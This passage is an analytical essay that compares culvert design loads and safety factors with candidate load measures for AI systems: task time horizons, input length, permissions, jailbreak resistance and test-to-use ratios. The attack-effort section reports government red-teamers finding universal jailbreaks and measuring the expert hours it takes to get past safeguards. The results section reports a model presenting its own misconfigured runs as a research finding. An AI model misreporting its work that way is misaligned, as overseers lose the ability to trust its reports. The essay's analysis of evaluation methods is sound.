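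Building upstream has a similar effect to heavier rain, because roofs and pavement shed water quickly instead of letting it soak in. In an FHWA comparison of two creeks in the same region of Washington State, the yearly peak flows of Mercer Creek rose over time, most likely because of development, while those of Newaukum Creek showed no trend over the same period. As early as 1956, federal road policy required designers of interstate culverts to assume the land development they expected 20 years later, and to make the culverts large enough to pass the 50-year flood or the largest flood on record, whichever was greater.

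The evidence on how a changing climate affects floods is more mixed. According to *Projected changes in rare extreme precipitation design values in the United States*, there is high confidence that extreme rainfall will increase in most areas if the world continues to warm. Records of past floods don't show a uniform increase. Lins and Cohn, whose work FHWA reviews, tested 60 years of yearly peak flows at 1,491 gauges and found significant trends at about 6 per cent of them, when about 5 per cent would be expected by chance alone. More of these trends were decreases than increases. Hirsch used longer records from 200 gauges and found significant trends at 54, 35 of them upward.

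This is partly because large rivers respond more to weeks of wet weather than to a single day of heavy rain. Most culverts carry small streams, which can respond strongly to one storm. In a Minnesota study that FHWA describes, projected increases of 4 to 32 per cent in the 100-year rainfall at Silver Creek raised the 100-year flood by 16 to 60 per cent.

Short records can also mislead. Peak flows on the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, appear to rise much more steeply if the record starts in 1925 than if it starts in 1882.

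New data can overturn a rating even if nobody can say how much the climate has changed. One of FHWA's case studies is a concrete box culvert in Barkhamsted, Connecticut, 7.5 feet wide and 8 feet high, which had been in place for about 66 years. The state requires it to pass the 100-year flood, and water starts to cross the road at about 610 cubic feet per second. Analysts estimated the flood from two sets of rainfall data:

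| Rainfall data | 100-year flood (cubic feet per second) | 500-year flood | Factor of safety, 100-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 atlas | 580 | 900 | 1.05 |
| Data through 2008 | 970 | 1,620 | 0.63 |

The culvert barely passes with the older data and fails badly with the newer data. The new 100-year flood is larger than the old 500-year flood. FHWA suggested testing the rainfall record for a trend and comparing the uncertainty in the two datasets, because some of the difference could come from better estimates rather than more rain.

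Meanwhile, a culvert's capacity can shrink as sediment and vegetation block part of the channel. In many forests, culverts usually fail because wood and sediment block the inlet. Gillespie and colleagues report that the blockage typically starts with twigs and branches not much longer than the pipe is wide. A flow calculation that assumes clean water leaves this out, just as the calculation for bolted seams left out bending.

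Scour, the erosion of soil from around a structure by moving water, can destroy a crossing that is strong enough and large enough. In 1987, two spans of a New York highway bridge fell into the swollen Schoharie Creek, a third followed, and ten people died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of New York Thruway (I-90) Bridge over the Schoharie Creek* blamed the bridge's owner for failing to maintain enough protective rock around the piers, which let the water erode the soil beneath them.

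### Updating the rainfall data and the method

NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, publishes the rainfall estimates that many American design standards use. The current edition, Atlas 14, assumes that extreme rainfall does not change over time. Its replacement, Atlas 15, is the first edition to account for such change. Volume 1 adjusts present-day estimates for trends in past observations, and Volume 2 uses climate models to project the estimates as far as 2100.

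The Trump administration paused contracts for the Atlas 15 project for about a month in 2025. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* reported that work on both volumes would continue. An engineer quoted in the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025) described the atlas as a move away from relying entirely on historical observations. NOAA scheduled publication for the lower 48 states in 2026 and for the rest of the country in 2027, and Atlas 14 remains the standard until the new estimates replace it. Early in 2026, the agency was still updating Atlas 14 for the East Coast, according to its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026).

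In its questions to reviewers of Atlas 15, NOAA lists projections for eight levels of global warming, from 1.5°C to 5°C. Atlas 15 will not specify which level an engineer should design for, and NOAA leaves it to users and other agencies to decide how to apply the estimates.

The simplest response to a growing load is to add a fixed percentage to the design flow. FHWA advises against this. It recommends first comparing the projected change in rainfall with the uncertainty that already exists in the historical estimate:

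climate change indicator = (projected rainfall − historical estimate) ÷ (upper confidence limit − historical estimate)

A designer can reasonably rely on the historical range when the indicator is below 0.4. A more detailed study may be worthwhile when it is above 0.8, and the design team decides in between. For a culvert in Mobile, Alabama, the historical estimate of the 100-year, 24-hour rainfall was 14.9 inches, with an upper limit of 18.9, and the average projection was about 17.8. The indicator is therefore about 0.7, so the projected change is large but still within the uncertainty of the historical data.

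The consultants who studied the Mobile culvert also considered adding two openings to the existing four, for $1.7 million. They treated a wetter and a drier future as equally likely. In their simulations, the benefits exceeded the cost in 97 per cent of runs under the wetter future but only 30 per cent under the drier one. FHWA praised the use of several climate models but objected that the consultants had built in caution twice. They had used a high rainfall estimate, with a 10 per cent chance of being too low, and then a high damage estimate with the same chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are too low is only 1 per cent. FHWA recommends deciding how cautious to be once, for the final result, rather than at every step.

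HEC-17 is now ten years old and remains on FHWA's list of guidance, *Extreme Events*, next to a 2023 manual on newer methods in highway hydrology. FHWA staff have also tried to isolate the effect of the climate. In *Infrastructure Resilience to Extreme Events & Climate Change*, Krolak, Girard and colleagues (2022) chose sites in national parks, where urban development is less likely to confuse the results.

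### A fatal collapse

Early on 28 June 2006, a culvert under Interstate 88 in upstate New York washed out after heavy rain. Binghamton's airport had received 4.05 inches the day before, half an inch more than its previous one-day record. Construction Equipment Guide, a trade publication, reported that two truck drivers died and that the collapse left a 50-foot hole across all four lanes. *Investigation of a Large Culvert Reconstruction Failure*, in the Transportation Research Board's database, confirms that the culvert at Carrs Creek collapsed in the flood but does not mention the deaths.

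The cause is less certain. The American Concrete Pipe Association (2014) described a metal culvert 30 feet in diameter and the loss of 150 feet of road. It said nobody had released a formal report on the cause, and mentioned speculation about corrosion and erosion. The association's members sell a competing product, so its account warrants some caution.

Spangler accepted a low factor of safety for concrete pipe partly because a buried pipe does not fail suddenly. That reasoning applies to a pipe with soil around it. A flood can wash the soil away, and the road may then collapse suddenly.

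The repair also failed. Builders filled the gap with lightweight foam blocks to reopen the road quickly, but the new road soon began to settle, and they had to replace the foam with lightweight stone.

### Tropical Storm Irene

Culverts faced a much larger test on 27 and 28 August 2011, when Tropical Storm Irene dropped more than 12 inches of rain on parts of New England. One Vermont gauge with 71 years of records measured a flow far above the estimated 500-year flood. The storm damaged or destroyed nearly 1,000 town culverts in Vermont.

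Gillespie and colleagues studied the upper White River valley and the nearby Green Mountain National Forest. They compared the width of each crossing with the stream's bankfull width, which is its width when the water reaches the top of its banks. Of 43 culverts the state had surveyed in the area before the storm, 15 failed. All 15 were narrower than their streams, averaging 54 per cent of bankfull width.

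This is weaker evidence against narrow culverts than it sounds. Nearly 91 per cent of the crossings in the state's wider survey were less than three-quarters as wide as their streams, so almost any group of failed culverts would have been mostly narrow. Showing that width made the difference would also require the widths of the 28 culverts that survived.

The Forest Service had recently replaced two crossings near the valley with "stream simulation" designs, which are at least as wide as the natural stream and have a natural bed running through them. Both survived undamaged, although the flow at one probably exceeded the 500-year flood. A third crossing, as wide as its stream but built to a looser version of the design, also survived.

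A bridge over Chittenden Brook was 35 per cent wider than the stream, but collapsing banks upstream sent down so much wood that the opening clogged. The stream went around the bridge and washed out the road leading to it. The bridge was unharmed, but repairs cost about $175,000.

Two crossings are too few to establish a survival rate. Larger groups elsewhere have also done well, including 93 crossings in Alaska's Tongass National Forest that had no major failures in floods with return periods of about 25 to 50 years. Those floods were smaller than the 100-year flood the design allows for, so they provide little evidence of how the crossings would perform in a flood that exceeds it. The USDA Forest Service's *Hydrologic risk assessment of forest road-crossings and culverts* describes a study with flow data from 1,387 watersheds that may provide firmer evidence on how design and size affect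 a culvert's vulnerability.

The extra cost is also uncertain. At three other crossings in the same forest, the wide designs cost 9 to 22 per cent more than the estimate for a traditional replacement, or about $9,000 to $21,000 each. However, this compares actual costs with estimates. All three wide crossings cost less than estimated, and if traditional culverts would have too, the true difference is larger. USDA's *Forest Service Stream Technology Can Prevent Road and Bridge Washouts* (2012) puts the extra cost at 30 to 70 per cent.

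Even so, the extra money may be well spent. Ignoring interest, another $21,000 pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $100,000 washout by 21 percentage points over the life of the crossing.

### Fitting the stream and planning for overflow

A traditional designer estimates the design flood and looks for a pipe that can pass it, usually with a headwater-to-depth ratio of 1.0 or more. A stream simulation designer starts by measuring a stable stretch of the natural channel nearby and copying its width, slope and bed through the crossing, rather than by applying a larger factor of safety to the flow. The designer then checks the 100-year flood, which must leave the ratio below 0.8. Gillespie and colleagues report that in practice the ratio is usually between 0.5 and 0.7, which leaves room for floating wood.

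The designer therefore sets the main dimension from something measurable at the site and uses the uncertain flood estimate as a check. A wide opening also lets wood and sediment through, which a larger design flow does not account for. But FHWA warns that if a culvert is oversized without regard to the stream, water may move through the barrel so slowly that sediment settles there.

No opening is large enough for every flood, so the designer also has to decide where the excess water will go. In Hancock, Vermont, Irene overwhelmed a 12-foot steel pipe designed for the 25-year flood. The pipe stayed intact, but the water it could not carry washed out more than 1,100 feet of road. The repairs and a temporary route cost nearly $1.2 million. Federal disaster money could pay for the road but not for a larger culvert, because the old one was undamaged.

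FHWA recommends several ways of limiting such damage:

- armouring the embankment, so that water can flow over the road without eroding it;
- building a section of embankment that will wash out first and is cheap to replace;
- setting a bridge higher than the road on either side, so that the flood crosses the road before it reaches the bridge;
- planning detours and arranging for repair materials before a flood.

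None of these increases how much water the culvert can pass, and FHWA says that designing for resilience does not have to mean designing for a larger flow. In some places it may be better to let water cross the road briefly than to pay for an opening large enough to prevent it. In Oklahoma, an interstate culvert normally has to pass the 50-year flood, but the state asks for at least the 100-year flood if the water has no way over the embankment.

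## Which quantities could serve as loads for an AI system

Engineers measure the soil load on a culvert in pounds and the flow of a flood in cubic feet per second. They can estimate either load before construction, then look for a culvert with a larger capacity. An AI deployer has no equally obvious quantity to estimate. The most likely candidates are the length of the tasks people give the system, the length of the text it must read, the number of times people use it, its access to other systems, and the effort attackers put into defeating its safeguards.

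### Four tests for a load

Culvert practice suggests four tests for a quantity that is to serve as the basis of a load class:

- measurement: the deployer can measure the demand before deployment, as an engineer can weigh soil before burying a pipe;
- shared unit: demand and capacity come in the same unit, so the deployer can divide one by the other;
- ordering: a system that survives more of the load will also survive less of it;
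- combination: different loads add up to a total, as soil and traffic do.

A quantity can fail some of these criteria and still be useful. One that fails the combination criterion may still support a class for systems that face only that load. Failing the ordering criterion is worse, because testers would have to try every load separately.

### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes on half of its attempts. It describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

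To find a horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which β × log₂(t) equals α. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by 1.39 ÷ β doublings.

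The gap between the two horizons is large. In August 2025, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong. The ratio of 5.5 implies a β of about 0.56. Extending the curve with that value gives the last two rows of this table:

| Success required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
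| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The capacity depends on the failure criterion, as a pipe's capacity depends on the crack width allowed in the test. A model rated for two-hour tasks when the deployer can tolerate one failure in two may be rated for only half-minute tasks when the deployer can tolerate one in a hundred. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks or a different choice of method could change the answer.

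Time horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the 50% success horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks.

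METR has since added longer tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon at 50% success were still 5.5 times the horizon at 80%, as it was for GPT-5, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about 7 hours at 80%.

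Task length only partly passes the measurement test. Someone has to time people doing the work, and few long tasks have been timed. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too. People also differ in speed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed, so the trend is more reliable than any single rating. But a deployer needs the rating, and an error of that size could cancel out a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

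Human task time works as a shared unit for load and capacity only if both are timed on people with similar experience. METR's times come from people who are skilled but new to the task, like a recent hire or a freelance contractor, while a deployer is more likely to time an experienced employee. If that employee needs 30 minutes for a job that would take a newcomer two hours, and the model is rated at one hour, the factor of safety appears to be 2. Calculated with the newcomer's time, it is 0.5.

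A model's rating can also change without any change to the model. In January, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, removing some and correcting others. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early GPT-4 version fell 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. A time horizon depends on the particular set of tasks used to measure it, whereas the three-edge bearing test gives a result in pounds regardless of which other pipes the laboratory has tested.

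Task lengths also fail the combination test, because they don't add. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, since a manager could divide them among a thousand people. Debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault might be a truly long task. If GPT-5 has an independent 80% chance of success on each of ten 25-minute tasks, it will complete all ten 11% of the time. Its fitted curve gives a single 250-minute task, which is the same total amount of human work, a 38% chance of success.

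### Why hard tasks do not guarantee easy ones

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested the ordering in *Humanity’s First Exam* by writing 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

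The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variations in a family, the five averaged 86 per cent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. The drop matters to a buyer who needs a right answer every time, even though some of it is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time.

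Kelly and colleagues contrast slips such as miscounting mugs with gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest. Difficulty for people is therefore not a load in the engineer's sense, because a system that can handle a harder task may still fail an easier one.

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selection matters less for ordering, because a load class is a claim about every smaller load, and a few counterexamples are enough to disprove a claim of that kind.

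The questions may be easy only for people. If counting objects in a picture is hard for a language model, then the model failed under a heavy load and the ordering still holds. The results give this some support, since 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But human difficulty would then be the wrong scale, because it mixes seeing, remembering, calculating and more, just as the depth of soil over a pipe mixes the weight of soil with the weight of trucks.

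Time horizons show the same problem among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore near 50 per cent, but that average describes few of the tasks. A firm that gives the model varied work may see it succeed about half the time, while a firm that gives it only one kind of two-hour job may see it always succeed or always fail.

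Inside AI companies too, agents' success rates depend on the kind of work. OpenAI published data on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They managed 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running models after training).

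The best reply to all this is that task length still predicts success on average. In METR's data, success falls as tasks get longer, and this has held through several generations of models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve, and found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall. A model that does well on four-hour tasks will usually do better on a collection of one-hour tasks. This doesn't determine the result on any single task, but many engineering ratings are statistical, and an insurer can work with averages.

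Nguyen and Fithian found that average difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Their method did not allow difficulty to fall as tasks got longer, so a flat stretch is the weakest relationship it could have found. They conclude that a model's horizon grows much more easily from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

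Equal factors of safety in task length don't give equal protection, whereas a factor of 1.5 on a pipe means 50 per cent more pounds wherever it starts. Suppose a deployer has a model with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and limits it to 5-minute tasks, for a factor of 5. On the logistic curve for GPT-5, success would rise to about 94 per cent. If difficulty is nearly flat in that range, the deployer will gain much less. Cutting task length from five hours to one, also a factor of 5, would make a real difference.

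Task length can still define a weaker kind of class, which covers only average performance on tasks up to a given length, drawn from the same collection the testers used. That may be enough for a deployer that has thousands of varied tasks and can catch errors cheaply. A hospital or bank with one critical task would do better to test that task many times than to rely on a rating for harder tasks.

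### Input length

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Models often become less accurate well before the window is full, so the window's size is not a capacity in the sense used for culverts. To state a capacity, testers have to set a failure criterion, such as answering fewer than 95 per cent of questions correctly, and find the longest input the model can handle without failing.

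With that addition, input length meets the tests for measurement and shared unit better than task length does. A deployer can count the tokens in last year's contracts or medical records without timing anyone. The count doesn't depend on an employee's experience, and a tester in another laboratory will get the same number if both use the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens.

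Ranking loads from lighter to heavier is most reliable when the question stays the same. A tester can ask for the payment date in a two-page invoice, then keep adding pages of irrelevant text and repeating the question until the answers go wrong. This is close to what the three-edge bearing machine does when it applies increasing force to one pipe. Kutomanov's test of GPT-4o mini was similar, but it added word-replacement rules instead of pages.

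Input length is a poor guide to difficulty when the kind of question varies. Finding a sentence that appears word for word in a 300-page report may be easier than reconciling two clauses in a 5-page lease. Shortening a text can also make the task harder. If someone cuts a 20-page contract down to the two pages on payment and leaves out the definitions, the model is less likely to answer correctly. A load class based on input length therefore has to specify the kind of question and require that the input be complete.

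Document lengths add up better than task times do. Two 50-page documents make 100 pages, and the deployer can compare that total with the rating, although it leaves out any extra effort of relating one document to the other. A deployer can often reduce the load by splitting it. METR notes that a search through a 10-million-word text isn't really a long task, because many copies of a model could each search a part. Splitting doesn't work for a question whose answer depends on several distant passages at once.

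### Number of uses, access and permissions

The number of uses easily passes all four tests. A deployer can forecast it, uses in different offices can be added together, and a system that gets through a million uses has necessarily got through the first thousand. But it measures exposure, not difficulty, so, like the return period of a flood, it belongs in estimates of rare failures.

An AI agent's permissions determine what it may read, change, send or spend. The deployer grants them and so knows them in advance, but they have no natural unit. A simple count would treat permission to read a public web page as equal to permission to transfer money. The relative scores in the proposal for AI safety buffers don't supply a fixed unit either.

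Lists of permissions can be ordered without a unit if one list counts as larger than another when it contains everything on the other and something more. But most pairs of lists can't be compared this way. If one agent can send email but not spend money, and another can spend money but not send email, neither has more access than the other. Ten separate permissions make 1,024 possible lists, and one list contains the other in only 11 per cent of the pairs.

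Even when two lists can be compared, the ordering holds only for the worst possible damage. Taking away a permission never increases the harm an agent is able to do, but it can increase the harm the agent actually does. Suppose a scheduling agent that can read calendars and send invitations has made no mistakes in testing. If the deployer removes its calendar access as a precaution, the agent may start scheduling overlapping meetings.

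The risks of separate permissions also can't simply be added together. An agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send messages out, so neither permission alone creates a risk of a leak. An engineer adds the bending that soil and traffic each cause in a pipe wall, but adding the leak risks of these two permissions in the same way would give zero, even though an agent with both can leak the files.

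A spending limit looks more promising because it is in dollars. A company that lets an agent spend $500 without approval could say exactly how much a mistake might cost. But raising the limit to $5,000 increases that potential cost without making the next purchase harder to get right. Traffic has the same role in Oklahoma's table of design floods, where a busier road justifies a larger design flood even though it doesn't make the stream rise.

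Permissions are therefore more useful as a condition on a rating than as a load, much as a pipe's required strength is given for a particular installation type. A deployer could rate a model at 25 minutes with read-only access to one database, and retest it whenever it gains a new permission.

### Attack effort

Attackers search an AI system for weak points. They can try one approach after another, learn from each failure and concentrate on whatever works. A flood may hit a culvert's weak point by accident, but that doesn't make the next flood more likely to hit it, and floods don't target the culverts with the thinnest walls. A load that adapts to the structure has no fixed size, which is a strong reason to doubt that a deployer can rate a system against attack at all.

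Security engineers have long faced this problem, and they still rate their products. Burglary-resistant safes are rated by how many minutes they resist stated tools. In the scheme run by the American testing company UL, a TL-15 safe has resisted people with common hand and power tools for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe has resisted a wider range of tools for 30 minutes, and a TRTL-30 safe has also withstood cutting torches for that long. Only the time spent using tools on the safe counts. Nobody claims that the safe is impossible to open. The owner compares the rating with the time an alarm company or the police would take to arrive, so capacity and demand are both measured in minutes.

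A similar quantity for AI safeguards is the time experts need to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs experts to try. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, they found at least one universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the work is taking longer for some models and some kinds of request. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose fortyfold. Computer Weekly reported an increase from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

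These figures show that testers can measure resistance in hours and that better engineering can increase it. An AI company that hosts its own model could also estimate the demand. If its staff usually notice and close a suspicious account within two hours of active work, and the safeguards withstood experts for seven hours, the factor of safety is 3.5. The calculation fails if the attacker can open a new account and continue from the same point. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, because anyone who downloads them can work on them for as long as they like.

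The comparison with safes also fails once someone has found a jailbreak. The safe's 30 minutes protect against every burglar, because even one who learns how someone else drilled the safe still has to bring a drill and spend the time. A person who finds a jailbreak after seven hours can share it with others, who may need only minutes to use it on any copy of the model until the developer fixes the weakness.

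The time a search takes also depends on luck. A search that takes seven hours on average can succeed early, whereas a pipe that cracks at 1,350 D will not usually crack at 200. If the chance of success were the same at every moment, an attacker would get through within the first hour about 13 per cent of the time. Testers would therefore need to use several independent teams and report the spread of times as well as the average.

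Safeguards that withstood one team for seven hours also withstood it for one, but this ordering doesn't carry over to other attackers, because an amateur may try something the experts overlooked. The hours of different attackers also don't add up in any simple way. Ten people working for an hour might try as many approaches as one person in ten hours, or might all try the same thing. A safe's rating avoids some of these problems by specifying the tools. A rating for safeguards would have to specify the testers' skills, the kind of harmful request and the software the testers used, and it would need a date because that software keeps improving.

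### Ratings for narrow uses

Input length is the strongest candidate for a load class, provided the use is narrow. For example, a firm might want a model to find the payment date in English invoices of up to 20 pages. Testers could try the model on invoices of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 pages, and require at least 99 per cent of the answers to be right at each length. If the model passes at every tested length up to 40 pages and fails at 80, it has a demonstrated capacity of 40 pages and a factor of safety of 2. The testers include the shorter invoices because a model that passes at one length could still fail at a shorter one. The rating covers one model, one kind of question and one set of permissions, and it would lapse if the firm began asking about penalty clauses.

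Task length could be the basis for a load class covering similar jobs, such as repairs to one company's software, if the deployer has many of them and cares about the average result. The tasks would have to come from the deployer's own work, because benchmark figures can be far from results in use. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

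None of these classes could cover a general-purpose model, because its users make different kinds of demands on it. Soil and trucks both press on the pipe, so the load from either can be measured in pounds, but a long document, a difficult proof and a determined attacker have no common effect that a tester could measure in advance. Even when tasks are measured only by how long they take humans, METR expects a model's time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

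The closest thing to a common unit comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. In one of Nguyen and Fithian's models, each AI has an ability α, each task has a difficulty θ, and the chance of success depends on α − βθ, where β scales the difficulty. This difference is what an engineer would call a safety margin, capacity minus load. A margin of zero means a 50 per cent chance of success, 1.39 means 80 per cent and 4.6 means 99 per cent.

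The drawback is that θ comes from the results of AI systems that have already attempted the task. For a new task, the deployer can only estimate it from human time or similar tasks, with the scatter already described. The scale also has an arbitrary zero point, so differences between values are meaningful but ratios are not. It can therefore give a safety margin but never a factor of safety. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.

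Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't solve the problem either. The research group Epoch AI publishes such an index, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks it down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Unlike a contractor who moves up a class of pipe, a software company that replaced Fable with the higher-rated Astra would get a weaker model for its purpose.

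The table gives a verdict on each candidate.

| Candidate | Measurable before deployment | Shared unit | More implies less | Loads combine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Roughly; many human times are estimates | Yes, if the same kind of person sets the times | On average only | No | Possible class for a family of similar tasks |
| Input length | Yes | Yes, in tokens or pages | Mostly, if the question stays the same | Yes, apart from the work of relating documents | Best basis for a class, for one kind of question |
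| Number of uses | Yes, as a forecast | Yes | Yes, for the same mix of uses | Yes | A measure of exposure, not of difficulty |
| Access and permissions | Yes, as a list | No | Only for the worst possible damage | No | A condition to attach to a rating |
| Attack effort | Roughly, in expert hours | Only where someone can interrupt the attacker | Only for the same attackers and tools | No | A dated rating against stated attackers |

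## Converting test results into expected performance in use

The invoice-reading model in the earlier example had a demonstrated capacity of 40 pages, but only on the testers' invoices. The firm's own invoices may include crooked scans, handwritten corrections and several dates that look like the payment date. An engineer converts a pipe's test strength into its strength in the ground by multiplying it by the bedding factor. An AI deployer needs a similar factor to convert a model's demonstrated capacity into its expected capacity in use.

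### The test-to-use ratio

The test-to-use ratio is a system's performance in real use divided by its performance in the test. To estimate it, the deployer runs the test and grades a sample of real work by the same standard. Each kind of use needs its own estimate.

Suppose the model finds the right date in 99 per cent of the test invoices and in 95 out of 100 real ones. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, which is close to 1 even though the error rate has risen from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The firm will see five times as many mistakes as it would expect from the test. A deployer who worries mainly about mistakes should also calculate the ratio of the error rates.

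The overall success rate can also hide differences between kinds of invoice. Say 80 of the real invoices were typed and the model got 79 of them right, while the other 20 were scans and it got 16 right. If scans later make up half of the firm's invoices, the expected success rate drops from 95 to about 89 per cent, even though the model reads each kind as well as before.

The bedding factor is strictly a ratio of two capacities, so the closest AI equivalent would be the longest invoice the model can handle in use divided by the longest it can handle in the test. Measuring this ratio takes much more grading, because each length needs its own sample. Naam's estimate that 80% time horizons from benchmarks are 33 times those observed inside OpenAI implies such a ratio of about 0.03. This figure compares task lengths at the same success rate, so it doesn't mean that the models fail at 97% of their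 work. Anyone who quotes a ratio therefore has to say which quantity it converts.

Converting a pipe's test result usually raises the expected performance, while converting an AI system's usually lowers it. An engineer who forgets the bedding factor will therefore usually just buy a stronger pipe than necessary, but a deployer who forgets the ratio will often expect too much of the system.

### Results on real work

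Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own employees carry out, and people graded the output by the standard Epoch expects of those employees. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Hong published in 2026, none met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 per cent. Dividing that percentage by a model's index score would give a meaningless ratio, because the index has a different unit and an arbitrary zero. But Lee's breakdown puts the two models within two points of each other on the index, so a buyer who had tested one could have predicted the other's result.

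AI models with the same rating may perform differently in use. Suppose two models tie on the index, but one scores 80 per cent on real work and the other 64. Their test-to-use ratios then differ by a factor of 80 ÷ 64, or 1.25. A buyer who measured the ratio on the first model and applied it to the second would expect 80 per cent and get 64. Engineers don't have this problem with pipes, because the same bedding factor applies to Class III pipe from any factory if the shape and installation are the same.

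Epoch's score is the share of items on its marking scheme that the output satisfies, and 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues warn that a task scored at 65 per cent has still failed, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. At a score of 65 per cent, performance in use is also 65 per cent if the deployer counts satisfied items, but both performance in use and the ratio are zero if the deployer counts only finished tasks that need no repair.

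The average probably understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because removing tasks that models already do well lowers it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A model's performance also varies with the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A law firm therefore can't take its ratio from Epoch's results, and a set of tasks that includes law won't give Epoch a reliable ratio either.

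For some kinds of work, there may be no way to convert a given test's results into expected performance. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as floor plans, advertisements and 3D models. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional made. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. Success rates didn't fall on projects that took people longer, so a client can learn almost nothing about a model's likely success on a freelance project by multiplying its time horizon by a factor.

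### Why tests are often milder than use

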